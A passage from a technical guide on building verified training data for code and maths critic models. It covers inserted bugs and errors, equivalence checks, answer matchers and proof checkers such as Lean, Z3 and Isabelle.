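Some of the changes that turned out to be equivalent look very much like bugs. One replaced `len(unknown) == 0` with `len(unknown) <= 0`, which makes no difference because a length is never negative. A test could expose the change only by replacing Python's own `len` function with one that returns negative numbers, which no reasonable task would allow. *NOETHER* (2026) reports five more such cases, all boundary changes in integer functions that make a negative number positive before using it. If the code flips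 the sign of `a` when `a <= 0` instead of when `a < 0`, only zero is treated differently, and flipping its sign changes nothing. These boundary changes are the same kind of edit as the dropped endpoint, so a developer cannot tell from the type of edit whether it is a bug.

### Comments that announce a bug

Meta's Automated Compliance Hardener (ACH), the system that Foster and colleagues describe, asks a model whether two versions of the code behave the same, without running them on any input. Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) describes a trial of ACH on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and other products between October and December 2024. The model that inserted the bug also makes the comparison. It answers yes if the two versions will always do exactly the same thing. Otherwise it answers no and explains how they could differ.

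Foster and colleagues compared these verdicts with their own reading of the sample, counting unclear answers as verdicts of equivalence. Precision is the share of changes labelled equivalent that truly were, and recall is the share of truly equivalent changes that the detector labelled as such. The last column of the table below, calculated from their counts, gives the share of changes labelled genuine that were actually equivalent.

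| Checks applied | Precision | Recall | Harmless changes among those passed as genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 0.79 | 0.47 | 26% |
| The model, with identical copies also counted as equivalent | 0.90 | 0.69 | 26% |
| Added comments stripped first as well | 0.95 | 0.96 | 3% |

Counting identical copies improves precision and recall but leaves the last column unchanged. A text comparison already removes those copies, so the detector's mistakes on the other changes remain. Someone using the model alone to label bugs would have mislabelled about one in four of the examples they kept.

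The improvement came from stripping comments. Of the 137 changes the researchers judged equivalent, 93 altered only comments. Foster and colleagues point out that a comment announcing a bug can easily lead the detector to classify an unchanged program as different. Removing the comments makes the two versions identical, so the model doesn't need to compare them.

They do not credit the final figures to the model's skill at recognising equivalent programs, because most of the changes were either obviously harmful or obviously harmless. Only 10 of the 381 took the human assessor noticeably longer to judge. A set of subtler changes would probably give lower figures.

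Meta also used a looser standard for a genuine change than a critic's developer should. Weak mutation testing counts a change as genuine if it alters the program's internal state at that point, even if the output stays the same. For example, replacing `for x in xs` with `for x in reversed(xs)` in the counting function alters the running total along the way but not the final count. The weak standard counts this change as genuine, but a critic would be wrong to object to it.

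Meta preferred precision to recall because wrongly discarding a real bug could lose it a useful test, while trying to test a harmless change only wasted computing time. For critic labels, recall matters more because a harmless change that gets through becomes a false bug report. Precision also matters if the developer reuses changes flagged as equivalent as examples of correct code, since at a precision of 0.95, one in twenty would contain a real bug.

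ACH then runs tests, and it obtained 571 that caught one of the 4,660 changes the detector had passed as genuine. Most of those changes therefore had no test that caught them, and someone developing a critic would have only the detector's classification as evidence that they were bugs.

### How well models recognise equivalent programs

Newer results range from near-perfect to worse than guessing, depending on the model and the code. Shu and colleagues tested 13 models on 3,302 Java and 1,088 C pairs, each containing an original method and an altered one, with all comments removed. They used half the pairs for training and measured performance by macro F1-score, which combines precision and recall for each of the two answers and averages the two scores.

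Small code models fine-tuned on the training pairs scored best, with 86.58% for Java and 91.57% for C. GPT-4, given only a prompt, scored 53.61% and 19.41%, little better than the roughly 46% and 14% it would have scored by always answering "not equivalent". Judging by its scores, it recognised only about one in twenty of the equivalent C pairs.

The fine-tuned models may be less accurate on unfamiliar programs than on the test set. Shu and colleagues divided the pairs at random within each label, so a model could train on some changes to a program and be tested on others. The GPT-4 scores are dated because they come from a 2023 version, and the study included no models trained to reason at length before answering.

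*EquiBench* tested 17 models on judging whether two programs are equivalent. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best accuracy at 78.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the pairs were hard because compilers had restructured whole programs. The models tended to call heavily restructured programs inequivalent even when they were equivalent.

Models now do much better on short programs. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applied between one and five edits to small MBPP programs and asked models whether each result was equivalent to the original. Qwen3-235B, an open model, was right on 99.69% of 4,500 pairs when prompted to reason step by step, and on 88.02% with a plain prompt. But GPT-4.1-nano recognised only 11.64% of the equivalent pairs, compared with 99.33% of the non-equivalent ones. The prompt included a worked example whose answer was "not equivalent", and removing it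 raised the share of equivalent pairs recognised only to 31.16%.

The weaker models in all three studies lean towards "not equivalent", which is the harmful direction for critic data because it labels harmless changes as bugs. The strong results on *SCRBench* don't show that models can recognise bugs the tests miss, which are likely to be harder. Saghatchian and colleagues kept a pair as non-equivalent only if a test had caught the change, and many of their changes were blatant, such as reversing every comparison in the program.

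### Deciding what to keep

After these checks, a developer has three groups of changes. Those with a witness are confirmed bugs, and the developer can add the witness to the test suite. Those with identical compiled code or a proof are confirmed harmless. The rest are unresolved, and discarding them is safest.

In *EquiBench*, Li and colleagues use this rule for assembly programs, labelling a pair equivalent if a formal verifier proves it and inequivalent if a generated test shows a difference. *DatalogBench* (2026), which tests how well models write queries in the logic language Datalog, had 70 altered programs that its test inputs failed to distinguish from the originals. Automatic checks proved 13 of them equivalent, and the benchmark leaves the other 57 unresolved instead of assuming that they are equivalent too.

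Confirmed harmless changes are useful as correct examples. If every program that looks edited is wrong, a critic can do well in training by spotting signs of editing, such as an unusually phrased condition. Including programs that look edited but work removes that shortcut. The rewritten comparison is a good example because a model produced it while trying to insert a bug, so it probably resembles the model's real bugs more closely than untouched code.

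A developer can also make harmless edits on purpose. Saghatchian and colleagues used five kinds:

- renaming the most frequent variable
- adding an assignment that nothing uses
- adding a block that never runs
- swapping the two sides of a comparison, so that `x >= lo` becomes `lo <= x`
- rewriting a `for` loop over a range as a `while` loop

After each edit they checked that the syntax tree had changed and that the program still passed all its tests within a time limit. The edits are designed to be harmless, and the tests guard against mistakes in applying them. To make non-equivalent pairs, they added exactly one harmful edit to the sequence. Their evaluation set has equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs for each number of edits from one to five, so the number of edits doesn't reveal whether a pair is equivalent. A critic's training set could be balanced the same way.

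Labelling a change correct merely because the search found no difference would be a mistake. In Straubinger and colleagues' hand-checked sample, four out of five such changes were bugs that a simple test could catch, and labelling them correct would have trained the critic to approve broken code.

The developer also needs to state what the label "correct" covers. An unused assignment does not affect the result, but a reviewer may reasonably object to it, and penalising a critic for the same objection would teach it to ignore untidy code. Stripping the `# BUG: no check for an empty list` comment makes the example just another copy of the base. Keeping the comment can show whether the critic reads the code or trusts the comment, but the scoring should then accept a critique that says the code is right and the comment is wrong.

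## Confirming errors in worked answers by checking results and recomputing steps

Most worked answers to maths problems end in a result with a known correct value. The final-answer check uses that value in place of a test, because a worked answer can't be run like a program. A developer takes a correct solution, alters one step, carries the change through the steps that depend on it, and keeps the example if the final result differs from the original.

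### A discount, a tax and four outcomes

Suppose a shop takes 20% off a price of 50 and then adds 10% tax to the reduced price. A correct solution has four steps:

1. The discount is 20% of 50, which is 10.
2. The reduced price is 50 − 10 = 40.
3. The tax is 10% of 40, which is 4.
4. The total is 40 + 4 = 44.

If a model alters step 1 to say that 20% of 50 is 15, the reduced price becomes 35, the tax 3.5 and the total 38.5. The total no longer matches the correct answer, so the check confirms the error.

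Suppose the model instead tries to spoil the solution by adding the tax before taking the discount. The tax is now 5, the price with tax 55, the discount 11 and the total 44. The total stays the same because both orders multiply 50 by 0.8 and by 1.1, so checking the total doesn't reveal the error. The step is still wrong, because the problem says to tax the reduced price, which makes the tax 4. If the problem had left the order open and asked only for the total, the same change would not have been an error.

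| Altered step | Final answer | What happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The error reached the answer | Keep it, with the label on the altered step |
| Wrong | Right | The error is real but did not reach the answer | Confirm the step another way and record that the answer is right, or discard |
| Right | Wrong | Something else broke, or the comparison of answers failed | Find the cause and relabel, or discard |
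| Right | Right | The change had no effect | Use it as a correct example if the other steps hold up |

Examples with a wrong step and a right answer are worth the extra work, because a critic trained only on errors that lead to a wrong answer can do well by checking the answer and ignoring the reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists several ways such examples arise. For example, a solver may find x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value of x, or jump from a flawed derivation to the right result without justifying it.

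### Wrong steps under right answers

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often solutions with a right answer contain a wrong step when nobody has inserted one. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest error in solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with a right answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, 18.8% of those to competition problems from MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% of those to problems from two Olympiad-level collections. A developer who takes a right answer as proof that a base solution is free of errors could therefore build about half of the hardest examples on solutions with an unlisted error.

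Those models date from 2024, but stronger ones have the same problem. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Zheng and colleagues counted missing justifications as errors, while Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as false just because it lacked support.

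Of the 24 errors, eight were in approaches the model dropped or steps it later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not change the answer. The other two undermined the argument for the answer. In one of these, the question asked how many eigenvalues of a certain kind lie below 14. The model claimed that two of them were exactly equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still right.

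Reference answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically unsound. A base that matches a wrong reference is also wrong, which causes the same problem as a test built from a faulty program's output.

### What follows the altered step

A developer can end the solution at the altered step, recalculate the rest by rule, or let a model write the rest.

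*RFEval* (2026), a test of how faithful models' reasoning is, takes the first approach. For mathematical problems, it prompts a model to write reasoning with a believable flaw and to stop right before the final computation, so nothing after the flaw can repair it. But this leaves no result to compare, so the developer has to confirm the step itself. If every flawed solution ends at its error and every correct one is complete, a critic can learn to blame the last step of any unfinished solution, so the developer should cut some correct solutions short too.

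Recalculating by rule works when the solution is a chain of calculations. If d is the discount, the total in the example is 1.1 × (50 − d), so any value of d other than 10 changes it. The program replaces d, recomputes everything that depends on it and rewrites the numbers in the text. The new solution contains one false step, and every later step follows correctly from it. The program needs to limit the values of d, because a discount of 60 would give a total of −11, and a critic can spot a negative price without checking any step.

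A model can continue solutions that no rule could, including those written mostly in words, but it may notice the error and fix it. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, provide some evidence of how often this happens, although they studied false tool results rather than altered solutions. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 tools for arithmetic and algebra, and secretly replaced one result per problem with a plausible false one. They independently checked that each false result was wrong, so they did not have to infer from the models' answers that the corruption had worked.

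Without a prompt to check their work, Haiku still gave the right final answer in 21 of 29 trials and Sonnet in 22 of 27. Checking only the final answers would have revealed nothing wrong in about three-quarters of these solutions. The models would probably be right less often on harder problems, since these were easy enough to do mentally and a repeated call to the same tool returned the true value. In 27 further trials across the whole experiment, the model never used the tool whose result the researchers had planned to corrupt. An altered step in a written solution can similarly have no effect if no later step depends on it.

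A repair also tends to be visible in the text of the solution. In one trial where the researchers made the models review their work, Sonnet received 88/5 as the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3. It worked out 16 by hand and wrote that the tool's result appeared incorrect. A critic trained on solutions like this would learn to look for the passage where the solver points out the mistake. Telling the continuing model to treat the altered step as correct should help, but the developer still has to find and discard solutions that contain repairs.

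### Which step carries the label

The error label belongs on the first false step. In the altered discount solution, step 2 correctly subtracts 15 from 50 but still gives a false price. Zheng and colleagues label only the earliest error because a later step can follow valid rules from a wrong value, and people can reasonably disagree about whether such a step is correct. A developer can leave the later steps unlabelled, so that the critic is neither rewarded nor penalised for how it judges them. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) applies the same rule to solutions with right answers. It prompts a model to mark the reasoning as flawed if any earlier step is invalid, and to name the earliest invalid step.

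When a model rewrites several steps, the first altered step may not be the first false one. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to alter correct solutions to create tests for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. One example asks for the product of four terms of the form 1 + cos θ, and the correct answer is 1/8. By step 7 the solution has correctly reduced the problem to a product of squared sines. In GPT-4o's version, the solution then turns to the formula for the sum of two sines, which does not help with a product.

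Song and colleagues label steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but the formula in step 9 is a true identity, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. The first false calculation is in step 12, which replaces 2 sin(π/4) cos(π/8), about 1.31, with an expression equal to √2, about 1.41. Step 14 contains a remark that the detour did not help, and step 15 gives the right answer without deriving it. Step 16, the last, reveals the error with a comment that the mistake did not change the result. A critic that approved step 9 would lose credit even though the step is correct. The final-answer check would not detect the error because the final answer is right.

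Whether a useless detour counts as an error depends on the labelling rule. Yeadon and colleagues do not count an approach that the solver tries and drops, but they do count a false claim made along the way. Under their rule the label on the sines example would probably move to step 12.

Without a record of the change, people often disagree about which step is wrong. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts out of at most five gave the same answer, and discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly for lack of agreement. Inserting an error avoids much of this trouble, because the developer knows which step changed and only has to confirm that it is false.

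### Recomputing the steps

A program can often confirm this without the final answer. It extracts each equation from the text, calculates one side from values the solution has already stated, and compares the result with the other side. In the altered discount solution, it finds that 20% of 50 is 10 and flags step 1. The other steps pass, because 50 − 15 is 35, 10% of 35 is 3.5, and the two add up to 38.5. The check therefore confirms the error and locates it.

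A computer algebra system can check a formula by subtracting one side from the other and simplifying. If the result is 0, the step holds wherever both sides are defined. Calculating both sides at a few random values is a quicker way to expose a false equation. In the sines example, ordinary arithmetic would have shown that step 12 was the first to fail.

Recomputing the steps doesn't show whether the solver set up the right calculation. Someone who reads "20% off" as paying 20% of the price gets 10, adds tax of 1 and reaches 11. Every calculation is correct, so only the final answer reveals the mistake. If the solver instead taxes the price before the discount, the arithmetic and the total are both correct, so someone has to compare the steps with the wording of the problem.

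These checks can also miss errors that depend on unstated assumptions. Dividing both sides of x² = 2x by x gives x = 2 and loses the solution x = 0. A computer algebra system will normally simplify x²/x to x without recording that x must not be 0, so it doesn't flag the error. Substituting x = 2 back into the equation doesn't help either, because 2 is a valid solution. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi used this kind of error when they made a tool return only 8 as the solution of x² − 11x + 24 = 0, which also has the solution 3. Substitution confirms 8, but Haiku found the missing root by using the fact that a quadratic usually has two.

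Recomputing steps can't catch an error in a purely verbal explanation. For part of a physics question that Yeadon and colleagues used, a model had to say whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. It answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. Since the final answer is right and there is no equation to check, a developer needs a knowledgeable reader, human or model, to catch the error, unless the argument is written as a formal proof.

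### When two answers are the same

The final-answer check also depends on a program that decides whether two answers are equal. The simplest such program compares them as text. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, point out that this can reject 1/e² − 1/6 when the recorded answer is (6 − e²)/(6e²), although both are the same number, about −0.0313. If an inserted change only rewrote the answer in this way, the check would wrongly confirm it as an error.

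Symbolic answer matchers fix many such cases. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open language model for code, describes one that builds a set of equivalent expressions for each answer by standardising the notation, evaluating the expression numerically and simplifying it with SymPy, a computer algebra library. Two answers match if their sets share a member. The developers also accept a match from Math-Verify, an open-source matcher from Hugging Face, so an answer counts as wrong only if both programs reject it, a rule that also suits inserted errors.

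Even good matchers reject correct answers fairly often. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular matchers on the output of a strong open model. More than 99% of the answers each matcher accepted were correct, but on average the matchers accepted only 86% of correct answers. A matcher may fail to equate 3 hours with 180 minutes, or an angle of 0.5π with 90°. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, found that more than 38% of the answers one matcher rejected were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two models agreed that it was, and a hand check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in one of the two answers being compared.

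The matcher's mistakes matter more when more of the altered solutions still reach the right answer. Suppose it misses 14% of equal answers. If 10 altered solutions in 100 still reach the right answer, it wrongly reports one or two of them as changed, which is less than 2% of all the changes it reports. If a model that continues the solution repairs 75 in 100, the matcher wrongly reports about 10 of those as changed, along with the 25 that really are, so about 30% of the reported changes are false.

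When answer matchers reject correct answers, the cause is often a trivial difference in formatting. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, and four matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. With Math-Verify's default settings, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and often the only difference was a full stop or a line break at the end. These percentages depend on the mix of rewrites Xin chose, so they don't predict how often a matcher fails on real solutions. But they suggest that removing stray spaces and punctuation before comparing answers would prevent many false rejections.

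Xin also found a matcher that was too lenient because it treated numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer when the correct value was 10,000 or more. An inserted error that changed 12,480 to 12,481 would therefore appear to have no effect, so whole numbers need an exact comparison. The same matcher returned no result on 12.7% of the rewritten answers. If the surrounding code treats a crash as "not equal", each crash will be counted as confirming an error that may not exist.

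A developer can catch many of these problems by first running the matcher on the unaltered base. If the matcher rejects the base's own answer, it will probably reject every altered copy too, whatever the alteration did. Asking for altered answers in the same form as the base's answer also helps. For the remaining problems, Huang and colleagues had a model recheck only the answers that the rules rejected. This recognised about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers and kept precision above 98%.

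Using a model as a second checker introduces its own errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule-based checker with a model judge on 500 answers. The checker rejected 52 correct answers, such as 0.028672 where the reference was 448/15625, and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. If a developer discards every example whose answer either method accepts, a lenient judge causes genuine errors to be discarded but adds no false labels.

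### Samples read by people, and errors nobody inserted

Recomputation and final-answer checks both miss some errors, so developers also have people read a sample. Song and colleagues started from solutions that human annotators had marked correct at every step, which is stronger evidence that a solution is sound than a correct final answer. After GPT-4o altered these solutions, five volunteers read 10% of the examples and judged more than 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable, and more than 98% different from the original. If the sample was representative, up to about 500 of the 6,216 examples could have a faulty alteration. Some of the intended flaws are redundant steps, which by the benchmark's definition do not affect correctness, so a final-answer check could not have confirmed them.

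Newer collections have moved to longer or less mathematical work. *LSR-Ben* (2026) asks for the earliest wrong step in scientific and logical reasoning. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers agents that use tools, and two experts independently labelled every step, agreeing on 89.1% of them. This is higher than in the physics pilot, but judging each step separately is a different task from finding the first error. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) covers reasoning about audio. It has two models from different families label the steps, and uses their agreement to decide what kind of human review each example gets. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) left out *ProcessBench* because its solutions are much shorter than those in newer benchmarks. Longer base solutions are also harder to confirm as correct, since each extra step could contain an unlisted error.

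Instead of inserting errors, developers can collect ones that models make on their own. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) save the solutions that a model writes while it trains to solve maths problems, and sort them by whether the final answer is right. They then give a small model each solution alongside a correct one, and it writes a step-by-step critique ending in a verdict. They keep the critique only if its verdict matches whether the final answer is right.

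The errors are natural, but nobody has recorded where they are. The filter checks only the verdict, so a critique can pass even if it locates the error in the wrong step. When a solution reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, the filter rejects a critique that finds the error and calls the solution incorrect, and keeps one that calls it correct. The surviving critiques were mostly of incorrect solutions, and reinforcement learning on them taught the critic to call nearly every solution incorrect. Yang and colleagues had to balance critiques of correct and incorrect solutions before continuing.

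## Confirming errors with proof checkers

A developer can check an argument by computer even when it has no final answer to compare and no equations to recompute, if someone writes it as a formal proof. A proof checker is a program that reads a statement and its proof in a formal language and verifies that every step follows. Most recent work uses Lean. As Jana, Kale and colleagues explain in *ProofBridge* (2025), people write Lean proofs with tactics, commands that each reduce a goal to simpler ones. Lean turns the tactics into a complete low-level proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. A developer has to trust only the kernel, so a proof that passes is equally trustworthy whether a person or a model wrote it.

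### What acceptance and rejection show

If Lean accepts a complete proof, the statement holds. But Lean also accepts, with a warning, proofs that have the word `sorry` in place of a missing part, so developers should search accepted proofs for such placeholders.

A rejected proof shows much less than an accepted one, because the statement may be false, but the proof may also have a gap, use the wrong name for a known theorem, or rely on an automatic tactic that is too weak. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models solve logic puzzles with Lean proofs and revise the rejected ones using Lean's error messages. The share of proofs that passed rose from 42.3% to 76.4%, so in about a third of cases Lean rejected the model's first proof but accepted a revised one.

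### One true inequality, altered twice

For all real numbers a and b, a² + b² ≥ 2ab, because the difference between the two sides is (a − b)², which is never negative. Suppose a model tries to insert an error by changing the coefficient 2. Changing it to 3 makes the statement false, but changing it to 1 gives a weaker statement that is still true. The following Lean code proves the original statement, refutes the version with 3 and proves the version with 1.

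```lean
theorem base (a b : ℝ) : a^2 + b^2 ≥ 2*a*b := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]

theorem altered_is_false : ¬ ∀ a b : ℝ, a^2 + b^2 ≥ 3*a*b := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h 1 1
  norm_num at h1

theorem weakened (a b : ℝ) : a^2 + b^2 ≥ a*b := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b), sq_nonneg (a + b)]
```

The refutation starts from the assumption that the altered inequality holds for all a and b. Setting a = 1 and b = 1 then gives 2 ≥ 3, which is false. The pair (1, 1) is a witness, like a failing test input. The inequality a² + b² ≥ k·ab holds for all real numbers a and b exactly when k is between −2 and 2, inclusive, so changing the constant introduces an error only if the new k is outside that range.

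Lean can also reject a proof of a true statement. The weakened statement is true, but Lean would reject a proof that used the simpler tactic `linarith` with only the fact that (a − b)² is not negative, because the conclusion doesn't follow from that fact alone by linear steps.

The negation has to cover the whole theorem, including its variables and assumptions. Negating only the inequality gives the claim that a² + b² < 3ab for every a and b, which is false at a = b = 0. Lean can't prove that claim, so the developer might wrongly conclude that the altered statement can't be refuted. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a prover whose instructions recommend negating the entire original statement because this form works reliably in Lean.

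### Proved, refuted or undecided

A developer should therefore try to prove both the altered statement and its negation.

| Result | What it shows | What to do with the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts a proof of the altered statement | The statement is still true | Use it as a correct example, unless the task demanded the original statement |
| Lean accepts a proof of the negation | The statement is false | Keep it as a confirmed error |
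| Lean accepts neither | Nothing about its truth | Discard it or give it to a person |

Only a proof of the negation confirms that the statement is false. The same prover's instructions allow a model to switch from proving to disproving only if it has a counterexample it can check in Lean or a rigorous proof of the negation. The instructions call "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" a fallacy. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (2025) applies the table to finding bugs in server software. If a model can't prove that a program meets its specification, it tries to prove the negation, and a person examines the cases where both attempts fail.

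*Learning to Disprove* (2026) makes false statements by dropping an assumption from a proved theorem. For example, one theorem about a sequence assumes, among other things, that the thirteenth term is not 420. Without that assumption the theorem is false, and a sequence whose thirteenth term is 420 is a counterexample. One model proposes the counterexample and another writes the Lean proof that it works. This is a useful way to insert errors, since forgetting a condition is a common mistake. The counterexample is still necessary because some theorems include assumptions they don't need, and dropping one of those leaves the theorem true.

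Chen and colleagues use Lean to check the labels of logic puzzles, each of which gives some premises and asks whether a claim is true, false or unknown. They keep a puzzle labelled "true" only if Lean accepts a proof of the claim from the premises, and one labelled "false" only if Lean accepts a proof of the negation. In one puzzle, the claim is that a man called Elian has bad taste. The premises imply that he doesn't lack refinement and therefore has good taste, and they rule out having both good and bad taste. Lean accepts a proof that he doesn't have bad taste, which confirms the label "false".

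The "unknown" labels have weaker support. Chen and colleagues check only that the puzzle's translation into Lean is well formed, and they note that failing to prove either a claim or its negation does not establish that the claim is unknown. For source datasets without an "unknown" label, they used a stronger model to help separate false claims from undetermined ones. Their labels also assume consistent premises. Lean can prove both a claim and its negation from contradictory premises, so a developer who has proved one should still spend some effort trying to prove the other.

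### Wrong steps towards true statements

Refuting a statement does not help when an inserted error breaks the reasoning but leaves the conclusion true. To confirm this kind of error, the developer needs a case in which everything the step relies on is true but its conclusion is false.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, find such cases automatically with a method called FoVer. They use Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They give Z3 each step's premises and the negation of its conclusion. The step is invalid if these can all hold, and valid otherwise.

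In one example from Kamoi and colleagues, a model has to decide whether B is false. It concludes that B is false because BA is false, although BA is just the name of a separate condition. Z3 can make BA false and B true, so the step is invalid. The conclusion is still correct, because another fact in the problem states that A and B are both false. Z3 would therefore have accepted the step if it had been given every fact in the problem. The check catches the error because Kamoi and colleagues supply only the premises that the step uses.

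The test is harder to apply in ordinary mathematics. Suppose an altered proof claims that a² + b² ≥ 2ab because (a + b)² ≥ 0. The step is wrong, since (a + b)² ≥ 0 only gives a² + b² ≥ −2ab. But no values of a and b make the premise true and the conclusion false, because the conclusion is always true. A developer can expose the error by writing p for a² + b² and q for 2ab. The step then goes from p + q ≥ 0 to p ≥ q, which fails at p = 0 and q = 1. This replacement discards the relation between p and q, so it can make a valid step that uses the relation look wrong.

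Another option is to alter a working formal proof. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) includes proofs broken by replacing one theorem with another, and records both names. If the original proof passes and the altered one fails, the developer knows which change broke it, much as with a fail-to-pass test. However, the new step may still be mathematically correct. For example, the substitute might be the same fact with its two sides swapped, which a person would accept but Lean might not.

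For arithmetic word problems, Kamoi and colleagues use Isabelle, another proof checker. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so they check one step at a time, replacing the proofs of all the other steps with `sorry`. Each step is therefore labelled on the assumption that the others are correct. If a step follows correctly from an earlier mistake, it counts as correct, and only the earlier mistake is labelled as an error.

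The resulting dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Two small models made the errors while solving the problems, so none were inserted. After training on these labels, a process reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B got better at telling right steps from wrong ones on *ProcessBench*, whose solutions are in ordinary language. Its score rose from 67.4 to 77.3, where 50 is guessing. Training may also have made the model too strict, since a proof checker allows no approximation unless the statement does, and a critic can learn to do the same. It rated a step that rounded 245/45 to 5.44 at 0.68, down from 1.00 before training, although the rounding did not harm the answer.

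Z3 can also certify inserted errors. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trains a model to judge translations of problems into Z3's language. Some of its examples come from corrupting exactly one condition in a translation, and Z3 shows that the result is no longer equivalent to the original. The position of the error is then known without asking a model. The benchmark leaves out items on which Z3 runs out of time or memory.

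### When the translation is wrong

Proof checkers only accept formal languages, so ordinary mathematics has to be translated first, usually by a model. Lean checks proofs about the translated statement, but not whether the translation matches the original. If it doesn't match, a valid refutation of the translation can lead a developer to label a correct statement as an error.

For example, a/b + b/a ≥ 2 holds for all positive a and b. If a model omits "positive" when translating, the formal statement is false. With a = 1 and b = −1 the left side is −2, and Lean accepts this refutation. The developer would then label a true statement as an error. Trying the same counterexample on the unaltered base guards against this. If it refutes the base too, the translation or the base is probably wrong.

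Kamoi and colleagues' data includes a badly translated question about ages. The formal version defines Simon's age in 2010 as his current age plus 2010 − 2022 + 2005, which makes him about two thousand years old. Isabelle accepted the steps that used this formula. The labels on these steps are still correct because the training examples show the critic the formal version. With the original question instead, the same labels would have taught the critic to accept wrong steps.

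*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) measures how often translation and checking go wrong. Its tool translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean, checks them and gives feedback in ordinary language. Experts reviewed 137 proofs that students wrote during the study. Of the 56 that were fully correct, the tool marked 11 as containing an error and another four as incomplete.

The rate of false alarms per step was much lower. Of the 1,020 correct steps that the tool had translated faithfully, it marked 40 as wrong. But the experts found only 95 wrong steps among the faithful translations, and the tool caught 94 of them, so about three in ten of the faithfully translated steps that it marked as wrong were correct. Often the model writing the proofs could not prove a valid step, especially if the student took an unusual approach. In other cases the student had not stated what kind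 of object a symbol stood for, and the tool treated a matrix as a single number. Guo and colleagues chose fast models so that students would not have to wait, and a developer who can run a stronger prover for longer should get fewer false alarms.

Translation can also hide an error. The tool translated 22 of the 117 wrong steps unfaithfully, compared with 18 of the 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so that two matrices being multiplied no longer had matching sizes. Lean can't express such a product, so the translation didn't compile, and the translating model corrected the slip despite instructions to keep the student's meaning. If this happened to an inserted error, Lean would accept the proof and the developer might label the example correct.

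Checks can catch some of these mistakes before a label depends on them. In *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), a refuter model treats each proposed formal statement as wrong and looks for trivial cases, faulty endpoints and missing nonzero assumptions. Another program reruns any counterexample before anyone changes the statement.

Jana and colleagues compare formal statements by trying to prove that each implies the other. This needs a formal version that the developer already trusts. The test is also weak when both statements are true, since each can then be proved without using the other, and so any two true statements imply each other. The inequalities with 2ab and ab pass the test for this reason, although one is clearly a poor translation of the other.

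This weakness matters for critics of translations into Lean. *CriticLean* (2025) has a model insert two kinds of error from a checklist into a correct Lean statement and explain them. The altered statement is then labelled as not matching the text it translates, but it may still be true. Proving or refuting it can't settle whether it matches, so the developer needs a person or another model to compare the two.

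### Lean labels for proofs in ordinary language

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to label ordinary proofs with Lean. They asked Claude models to prove about 17,800 formal statements, writing each step as a sentence and a line of Lean. The models did not see Lean's response, so they couldn't repair their mistakes. The models made these errors while trying to write correct proofs, so the errors were not inserted.

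Because each sentence has its own Lean code, an error message points to one step. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues label the steps before the first failure correct, and the failing step and everything after it incorrect. Under Kamoi and colleagues' rule, by contrast, a valid later step still counts as correct. A second model then reads the error message and decides whether the failure is a mathematical error or a problem with the Lean code. If the problem is with the code, the model gets one attempt to fix it. The finished collection has 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs, and 4,264 of those proofs are labelled incorrect.

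The researchers audited the labels before filtering out doubtful proofs, by having Claude Opus 5 judge the proofs without seeing their labels. It disagreed with the label on one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. One would expect this difference if the proof checker's acceptances are more reliable than its rejections.

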